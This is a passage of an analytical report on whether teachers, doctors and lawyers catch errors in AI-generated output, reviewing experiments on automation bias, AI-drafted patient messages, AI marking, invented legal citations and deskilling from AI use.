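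The quality scores were too coarse to reveal individual errors. One of the four criteria covered both accuracy and the general quality of the science, so a wrong answer in an answer key might lower a lesson's score by only one or two points out of 20, and clearer slides could offset that. Even this small drop depended on the reviewers noticing the error themselves. No one had planted mistakes and counted how many reached the final version.

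Light use also makes the quality results harder to interpret. ChatGPT teachers typically used it for one or two activities in a lesson, most often to write questions or find ideas, so the panel compared lessons that might include a ChatGPT quiz with lessons that did not. Aila's effect on average quality could be even harder to detect. Suppose lessons planned with Aila scored three points lower than others on a 20-point scale, a serious loss. If teachers used Aila for 7 percent of the lessons reviewed, the same share as for their lessons overall, the group's average would fall by only 0.2 points. The comparison group could also use other AI tools, so some of its lessons may have started as AI drafts too.

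The teachers also had good standards to check against. The ChatGPT group worked within their departments' schemes of work, which set each lesson's objectives, and Poet and Aston note that almost all were science specialists. Aila draws where it can on Oak National Academy's library of resources, which subject specialists have written and checked. Oak quotes a teacher who has "faith" in Aila for this reason. That trust is partly justified, because the library should reduce errors in a draft. But it may also lead teachers to check less, and a draft based on reliable material can still contain new mistakes. Both trials found that teachers who were less confident in their subject saved the most time, and these teachers are likely to find checking hardest.

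The Education Endowment Foundation's next trial will test a short guide to Microsoft's Copilot in colleges for students aged 16 to 19 from February 2027, according to *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning*. About half of the teachers will share lesson materials, and researchers may observe some lessons. This will add some detail, but the trial will again compare two groups of teachers that may both use AI.

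Neither of the completed trials tested heavy use. Teachers used both tools less as the weeks went on, and about one in five in the Aila group never used it. A teacher who used Aila for two lessons a week could check each one for ten minutes and still keep most of the time she saved, if she had not been checking before. If she used it for all 25 of her lessons, the same check would take 250 minutes a week. That is 51 minutes more than the comparison group spent on all their preparation, so she would have to check each lesson more quickly or leave some unchecked.

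## Do teachers, doctors and lawyers catch errors in AI output?

The English lesson-planning trials could not show whether teachers catch errors, because they included no planted errors. Most experiments with known errors have tested doctors. The largest such experiment on teachers was about marking, and the error was unusually easy to find.

### A wrong mark next to the right answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw five answers from one piece of student work in their own subject, a list that labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which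 deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient.

The researchers also chose at random whether to tell the teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. Nothing else differed, so any systematic difference in the teachers' corrections must come from the label. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers calculated

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

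A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of zero.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger under the AI label (95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without these adjustments, the gap was 0.20 points, or about 14 percent, larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

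A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is small, but the gaps themselves are much larger under both labels. If every teacher had kept the proposed mark, the average gap would have been 3 points. Roughly half of that error remained when the mark was too harsh and about 60 percent when it was too lenient, even though the teachers only had to count the correct answers and multiply by two. Their review was better than none, but a school that relied on it to make AI marking safe would still let about half of the error through.

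The averages do not show how individual teachers went wrong. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers kept the 5 and the rest gave the fair mark, or that all of them noticed the error and settled on a compromise such as 6.5. A reminder to check might help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the teachers had noticed the error but not fully corrected it.

Some of the gap may also have causes other than the proposed mark, and no group graded the same work without one. Some teachers may dislike giving any student a 2, or may give credit for a wrong answer that shows some understanding. These tendencies would help explain why the gaps were larger for the weak work, regardless of who had supposedly marked it. They can't explain the difference between the labels, which persisted when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

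### Why teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI

After entering their mark, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. Perceived ability had the strongest link to the label's effect, statistically accounting for 73 percent of it in the harsh scenario, compared with 47 percent for perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people read harshness as a sign of competence. A lenient AI got no such benefit, and teachers rated it below a lenient colleague on all five qualities. These lower ratings were associated with firmer corrections.

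This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers gave the ratings after marking the work, so a teacher who had kept a harsh mark may have called the AI competent to justify her decision. The paper also reports the ratings inconsistently. In its analysis of the harsh scenario, the AI label raised perceived ability, but elsewhere it says teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. These problems don't undermine the evidence that the label affected marks, because the label was randomly assigned.

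Confidence with technology did not protect teachers from the effect. In the harsh scenario, the AI label widened the gap by 0.49 points among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, while the effect among other teachers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The label also had a clear effect among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44) and those in the humanities (0.53), but not among their counterparts. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, these results give schools no reason to expect that their most tech-confident teachers will be better at checking AI marks.

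The effect also occurred despite the teachers' general scepticism about AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. Most of the written reservations were that an AI would not have information about students' circumstances, such as illness or a difficult home. A teacher with that objection can still assume that a machine has added up five answers correctly.

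The experiment leaves out much of what makes marking difficult. Each teacher marked one piece of work by a fictional student, in a survey that took a median of seven minutes, and the reward for finishing was a 50-cent donation to charity. Goulas and colleagues did not vary the time available. They point out that time pressure, fatigue and ambiguous answers could make teachers either rely more on the AI or judge more independently. The checklist probably made the teachers' corrections better than they would be in practice, where teachers have to decide for themselves which answers are right. A registered follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, will test whether explanations and information about context help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad.

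In a real class, a student may catch an overly harsh mark that the teacher missed. If she gets 5 for work worth 8, she has a reason to complain, provided she can see how the teacher reached the mark and feels able to object. She will probably not report a mark that is too generous, such as a 5 for work worth 2.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors in many health systems now receive AI drafts of replies to their patients' messages. The task is close to a teacher's review of AI feedback, because a professional reads a short text and decides whether to send it under her own name. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

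- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts and, on average, missed the errors in about two thirds of them. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and each draft was sent unedited by 35 to 45 percent. Only one physician corrected all four.

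If at least 65 percent of the physicians missed an error and at most 45 percent sent the draft unedited, then at least 20 percent edited the draft but left the error in. Some of Tutoria's teachers may have done the same.

In the ketoacidosis error, the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses and omitted the possibility that the child needed urgent care. Only five physicians caught this. Omissions are hard to notice, as with the AI civics plans, but most physicians also missed the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text.

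Nineteen of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no group reviewed a set of drafts with a different error rate.

No group replied to the same messages without AI, either. A tired doctor writing her own reply might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, so the draft may not have caused that error. The outdated vaccine advice is different if the doctor knew the current guidance, because she would have had no reason to write it herself.

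Doctors seem more selective in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts they were offered and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous detail in the drafts can also add to doctors' editing time. A doctor in a real clinic can ignore a draft and write two lines of her own, and she knows that a patient will act on them. But the simulation shows that doctors can edit drafts often and still miss most of the serious errors.

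### Doctors and wrong diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which recommendations each participant had received, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

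| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, and all six cases were about equally hard, the unadjusted share of correct diagnoses in the cases with faulty advice fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62 percent. Physicians would then still have diagnosed most of those cases correctly. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may never have read the faulty advice.

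The drop is hard to interpret because the comparison group had correct advice. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 80 percent of these cases correctly, then correct advice raised their accuracy by about 10 points and the faulty set lowered it by only 4. If they would have reached 90 percent alone, the errors caused almost the whole drop. A third group without ChatGPT could have distinguished between these possibilities.

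An earlier trial suggests that the benefit of good advice can be small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, then bad advice caused most of the drop in their scores. But the physicians in Pakistan had more training in using AI and worked on different cases. A later experiment of the same kind tested a remedy, a behavioural nudge given to 72 AI-trained physicians (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

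*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned a standard category to each of 50 mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
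|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but they were still wrong more than half of the time. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so the three groups would have seemed almost equally skilled in a test that used only correct AI output.

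Professionals may miss an AI's error even when they see evidence that contradicts it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The doctors then saw how the patients fared. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. Teachers could make a similar mistake if software labels a student as weak in fractions and they interpret her next few answers in that light.

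Some medical evidence points away from deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that physicians had copied the AI's assessments. Notes written with and without the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. The trial is weak evidence about error-catching, because the researchers did not plant errors and a physician can avoid copying an assessment by not using it.

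### Professionals who trust AI too little

The experiments so far mostly test what happens when the AI is wrong. A reviewer who rejected everything would score very well in them but be useless in practice. Other experiments also measure what professionals lose by disregarding correct AI output.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing them improved accuracy when the AI was confident that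 a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form,

updated odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the AI's estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A person who weighs the AI correctly has *b* = 1. Someone with automation bias has *b* above 1, and someone with *b* below 1 shows what the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

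The two mistakes can partly offset each other. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a 20 percent probability, and the AI's estimate, taken by itself, multiplies the odds of disease by 4. If that evidence were independent of hers, the updated odds would be 4 to 4, or 50 percent. But the AI's estimate is based mostly on the same shadow she saw, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives 27 percent. If she ignores the overlap but gives the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 2 and arrives at 33 percent, which is still too high even though she discounted the AI.

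Teachers can also share a chatbot's errors. A teacher who vaguely remembers that all arteries carry oxygenated blood may feel reassured when the chatbot's answer key matches her memory. But if she and the chatbot both learned the rule from simplified textbook accounts, the match is little evidence that the rule is true. An answer key from a carefully edited textbook that covers the pulmonary artery, which carries deoxygenated blood, would be better evidence.

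A Danish experiment tested whether doctors treat an AI differently from a familiar test that is just as accurate. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians six descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. The researchers attributed the result to an AI tool for some physicians and to a urine dipstick for the others. Both supposedly detected 80 percent of infections and gave negative results for 60 percent of patients without one.

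The physicians changed their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI than to a dipstick result. If a dipstick result moved an estimate by 20 percentage points, the same result from the AI would move it by about 12. Roughly a third of the physicians hardly responded to the AI. They tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but otherwise mostly resembled their colleagues. In Greece, too, the teachers most comfortable with technology gave the AI's harsh marks more weight.

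At the stated accuracy, a negative result should count for more than a positive one. For a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection, a positive result raises the probability to 67 percent, while a negative result lowers it to 25 percent. The physicians allowed for this with the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. They also treated a positive dipstick shown alongside a positive AI result as new evidence, although they knew the AI had already used the dipstick result.

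This experiment does not measure whether physicians catch errors, because the patients were hypothetical and no result was known to be wrong. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of unfamiliarity. Danish physicians have used dipsticks for years and had never seen this AI tool, so they might have been just as cautious about a new chemical test.

Other studies also often find that people distrust algorithms. A 2026 Medical Economics report cites a finding that, in about three quarters of studies on the subject, people tended to override algorithmic advice even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

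The two bodies of evidence contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose a reviewer accepts 60 percent of an AI's suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. She will seem to trust the AI too much in an experiment that plants errors, because she accepts 60 percent of them, and too little in an experiment with an accurate AI, because she rejects 40 percent of its correct suggestions. Her problem is that she can't tell which suggestions are wrong, so telling her to trust the AI less would lead her to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. The reviewers in these experiments were more discerning, but the radiologists' results fit the pattern, since the AI's help made them less accurate in just the cases where its predictions were least certain.

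### Lawyers and invented citations

The best-known failures to check AI output come from courts. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to check whether a case was real by asking ChatGPT, the same source that had produced the error, and it answered that the case was real.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other material fabricated by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of them involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes. It also can't show how often lawyers miss invented citations, because nobody knows how many such citations they had the chance to catch. The number of recorded cases is roughly

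filings drafted with AI × share of drafts with an invented citation × share of those that the filer misses × share of the misses that a court notices and writes about

The number of recorded court cases involving invented citations is consistent with either hardly any checking or very good checking, because we don't know how many AI drafts contained one. Suppose courts record half of the filings with invented citations, so that 500 recorded cases mean 1,000 filings in which somebody missed one. People would have caught the problem in half of the drafts if 2,000 had contained an invented citation, and in 99 percent if 100,000 had.

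For the same reason, a rising count does not show that checking has got worse. More people may be using AI to draft filings, or judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting fabrications. More reliable models would lower the count even if nobody checked more carefully.

The cases do show that some professionals skip easy checks even when mistakes can have serious consequences. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database within a minute or two, and she risks a fine and public embarrassment if it is false. Checking a citation is much easier than finding a missing diagnosis or solving every problem on a maths worksheet, so the lawyers who were caught probably had the skill to find the error but did not look.

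Courts also have a second check that schools lack, because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the citations in a brief, and the judge may look them up too. Nobody has a similar incentive to find the mistakes in a worksheet, and no public record lists wrong answer keys. The lack of a comparable count for teachers is therefore not evidence that they check better than lawyers.

### How far the experiments carry over to teachers

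The four experiments that gave professionals known errors differ most in what they used for comparison:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek marking | 1,339 teachers | 100% (one mark each) | The same mark, attributed to a colleague |
| Patient messages | 20 physicians | 22% (4 of 18) | None |
| Diagnosis | 44 physicians | 50% (3 of 6) for the group given errors | Error-free AI advice |
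| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 24% (12 of 50) | The same radiologists with correct suggestions |

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. A teacher who uses a current chatbot for ordinary school topics will probably meet far fewer. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and they get fewer hints that a tool is unreliable, so teachers could catch a smaller share in practice than these reviewers did. But the reviewers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because no bad reply in the simulation could have harmed a patient and no student would have received the Greek teachers' marks. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

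Small samples add to the uncertainty. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the miss rate among all similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. Even at the lower end, more than four in ten would send a dangerous message. The sample is therefore large enough to show that review can fail badly, but not how the failure rate varies with the type of error or the doctor's experience. The Greek sample is far larger, but it covers only one task and one size of error.

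Only the Greek experiment compared an AI's work with a person's. When the mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers left almost as much of the harsh error in place as when it was attributed to AI, and slightly more of the lenient error. Most of their failure to correct the mark therefore had nothing to do with AI. The same could be true of the physicians. If Biro and colleagues had presented the 18 drafts as a nurse's work, the physicians might have sent just as many of the faulty ones. The problem would then lie in reviewing other people's drafts in general, and schools would gain little from warning teachers specifically about AI. They would have more reason to ask how many errors material from each source, such as a chatbot, a website or a colleague, contains before a teacher sees it.

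## Does relying on AI drafts weaken the skill that checking needs?

Most of the professionals in these experiments learned their work before generative AI could do any of it. Teachers who start their careers now may write far fewer lessons themselves, so their checking in ten years' time could be better or worse than the experiments suggest. Experienced teachers may lose a skill that they no longer use, and new teachers may never acquire it. Skill may also move from writing lessons to judging them, because a teacher who works from AI drafts gets less practice in writing and more in judging. Tests taken without AI could tell these changes apart:

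| Change | Writing a lesson unaided | Finding faults in a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers lose skill | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| New teachers never acquire skill | Stays poor | Stays poor |
| Skill moves from writing to judging | Gets worse or stays poor | Holds steady or improves |

Oversight depends on finding faults, but most researchers have tested whether people can do the work unaided. That is a good substitute only if finding faults requires the ability to do the work.

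### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the best-known argument that supervisors need the skill to do the work they oversee. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls had taken over much of the operator's job. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the system and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal running because something unusual has gone wrong. But operators build and keep that skill by running the process themselves and seeing the results, and automation removes this practice.

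After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore no longer be skilled at running the plant by hand. Her successors, who have never done so, may not have the skill at all. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the fewest chances to practise.

The worksheet on blood circulation shows how this could happen to a teacher. To write her own question about arteries, the physics graduate would have to open the textbook, choose a fact and work out the answer. She would probably come across the pulmonary artery. If a chatbot wrote the question, she would come across it only if she already suspected that the answer key was wrong.

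Bainbridge's argument only partly fits lesson planning. A plant operator may go months without touching the controls, but a teacher teaches every lesson she has reviewed and sees where the class gets stuck. This feedback should preserve some of her skill, although students will rarely notice what a lesson has left out. Some checks also require little skill. A teacher can compare an answer key with the textbook's key even if she has not written a question for years. Bainbridge's worry applies most to faults that an external standard does not reveal, such as omissions and unsuitable tasks.

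Teachers who use AI lightly lose little planning practice. Those in the Aila trial used the tool for about 7 percent of lessons and could plan the rest as before. But if a teacher uses AI mainly for unfamiliar topics, she gives up the planning that would have taught her the most.

### The older debate about packaged curricula

Teachers relied on other people's lesson plans long before AI, and education scholars have argued for decades about how this affects their skill. In *Teachers and Texts* (1986) and other work, Michael Apple, an American critic of commercial curricula, argued that packaged courses deskill teachers by separating planning from teaching. When a publisher supplies the objectives, worksheets, tests and even the words to say, he thought, teachers lose the skill of designing lessons for their own students and get better at managing the package instead. Apple took the idea from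 studies of industrial work, in which managers had separated planning a job from doing it.

He also linked deskilling to lack of time. As teachers' workloads grow, they rely more on ready-made material, often willingly, because they have no time to make their own. The teacher who turns to a chatbot at nine in the evening seems to be in much the same position.

Research on scripted programmes, which tell the teacher what to say and do, supports Apple only in part. Some of these programmes, including Direct Instruction and Success for All, have raised students' test scores. But a good script can help students while their teacher learns little, so higher scores don't settle whether teachers lose skill. *Curriculum Materials for Elementary Reading* (Valencia et al., 2006) followed four new teachers through their first years in the job. The teachers who learned least about teaching reading had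 started with weaker knowledge and worked with more restrictive materials in more controlling schools. With only four teachers, the study could not separate the effect of the materials from the effects of the teachers' knowledge and schools.

The main reply to Apple is that good materials can teach the people who use them, as Deborah Ball and David Cohen argued in *Reform by the Book* (1996). A teacher's guide can explain why one activity comes before another, show the mistakes students typically make and suggest how to respond. A new teacher who works through such a guide may learn more than she would by planning alone.

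A chatbot can provide similar explanations on request and, unlike a printed guide, can answer follow-up questions. But teachers in the English ChatGPT trial rarely asked it even to refine its output. Its explanations may also be less reliable, because it can produce a plausible reason for a poor choice. Curriculum writers can say why they chose an activity and what happened when they tried it in a classroom.

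Any loss of skill also matters more with AI than with published courses, because editors have already checked those courses, while the teacher is often the only person who checks a new AI worksheet.

### Teachers who plan with AI and are then tested without it

New teachers are the obvious group to study because many already use AI while they train. In *From Prompts to Practice*, about three quarters of the 103 trainee teachers who answered a survey had used chatbots to plan lessons on their school placements. Only 13 percent of those invited responded, so the true share could be quite different.

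So far, the few experiments that later tested people without the AI have found gains. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *Effects of Gen AI in Enhancing Pre-service Teachers' Instructional Design Competency*, studied 30 trainee chemistry teachers in Shanghai. In the first week, all 30 planned a lesson without AI. In the second, 15 planned with an AI tool and 15 without. In the third, everyone again planned without AI. Experts scored how well the plans guided students through an inquiry, from catching their interest to evaluating what they had learned.

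| Experts' average score | AI group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2, AI group uses the tool | 76.4 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Week 3, nobody uses it | 74.6 | 66.3 | 8.4 |

The AI group kept nearly two thirds of its advantage after losing the tool. This could be real learning, because a trainee who has seen a good plan in the required format can imitate it a week later. But the groups may not have started at the same level. Although their first-week scores did not differ significantly, the reported test result implies a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 at the end. If the AI group was ahead in the first week, that lead could account for more than half of its final advantage. The researchers did not adjust for first-week scores when they compared the final ones.

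Torki, Rahimi Esfahani and Kiyoumarsi (2025), in *AI-Assisted Lesson Planning and Teacher Development*, ran a longer experiment with 42 working English teachers at private language schools in Iran. For four weeks, half planned lessons with ChatGPT and half with textbooks and syllabuses. All then planned a lesson without AI. The ChatGPT group's score for the critical thinking visible in the plan, on a scale from 5 to 20, rose from 12.4 to 15.8, while the other group's rose from 12.2 to 13.0.

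However, the ChatGPT group also received coaching. In each weekly session, a trainer demonstrated useful prompts, and the teachers justified their decisions and assessed how reliable ChatGPT's output was. The comparison group did the same planning tasks without coaching. The experiment therefore suggests that teachers can learn from AI drafts when someone makes them examine the drafts, but busy teachers who use ChatGPT on their own don't get that coaching. The coaching might also have worked just as well with textbook lessons.

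Both experiments tested how well teachers could write a plan, but not how well they could find faults in one. They also lasted weeks, and deskilling could take years.

### Learning depends on who does the thinking

Experiments with students suggest why results could vary. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study of high-school maths by Bastani and colleagues. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than those who practised without AI, but worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Safeguards in the software reduced the harm, but students who used that version still did not do significantly better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

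Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning benefit instead. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI for this scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used AI to explain the material but faded among those who had it write for them.

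That contrast is suggestive, but students chose how to use the AI, and those who delegated the writing may have been less interested in the topic. The 9 percent of users who mainly delegated were also few, roughly seven people if about half of the students had access to AI and 70 percent of those used it.

Contractor and Reyes also describe two studies of professional skills. After using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better work on their own, but junior ones did not. Software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library did much worse when later tested without AI. Senior lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can see what is good about it. If teachers are similar, AI drafts could widen the gap between experienced and new teachers.

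How trainees use AI matters for the same reason. In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Collaborative Lesson Planning*, 27 trainee teachers used it mainly as a direct source of information. It supported analysis and creative thinking early in planning but contributed less during revision, when a teacher would normally look for faults.

### The Polish endoscopists

The most widely cited evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI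 in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a statistically significant drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They suggest that doctors who got used to the software became less motivated and focused without it.

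Other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired, and the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

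One result in the study makes me doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations in which they used AI, compared with 28.4 percent before the software arrived. Yet randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. A change in patients or workload would lower the later rates both with and without AI. Lost skill could also lower both, but only if it outweighed the software's help. The difference was not statistically significant, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the lost-skill explanation.

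A Norwegian follow-up study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
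|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was significant. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, this group's results before and after using AI were almost identical, so these doctors apparently neither lost skill nor gained any from the software. The study could have missed a modest change, particularly because some of them performed few examinations in the last phase.

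The two studies may both be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. A teacher who uses a chatbot for some lessons and not for others is more like the Polish doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says more research is needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

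Some evidence even suggests that AI helps doctors learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study evaluated only six doctors. The software highlights possible polyps on the image the trainee is viewing, so she can learn where to look. A chatbot that writes a finished worksheet does not highlight its own mistakes in this way.

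### Does skill move from writing to judging?

Detection rates in Poland may have fallen because doctors shifted their attention rather than because their ability declined. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the original study. When software reliably looks for polyps, doctors may scan each image less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

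Knowledge workers report a similar shift. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Many said they spent less effort gathering information and producing text, and more verifying the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

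These are people's own reports of their effort, which don't measure their skill. A teacher who spends less effort on a familiar worksheet may still be able to examine a difficult one. The link with confidence could also run in either direction, since people who examine the AI's answers closely may find more mistakes and so trust it less.

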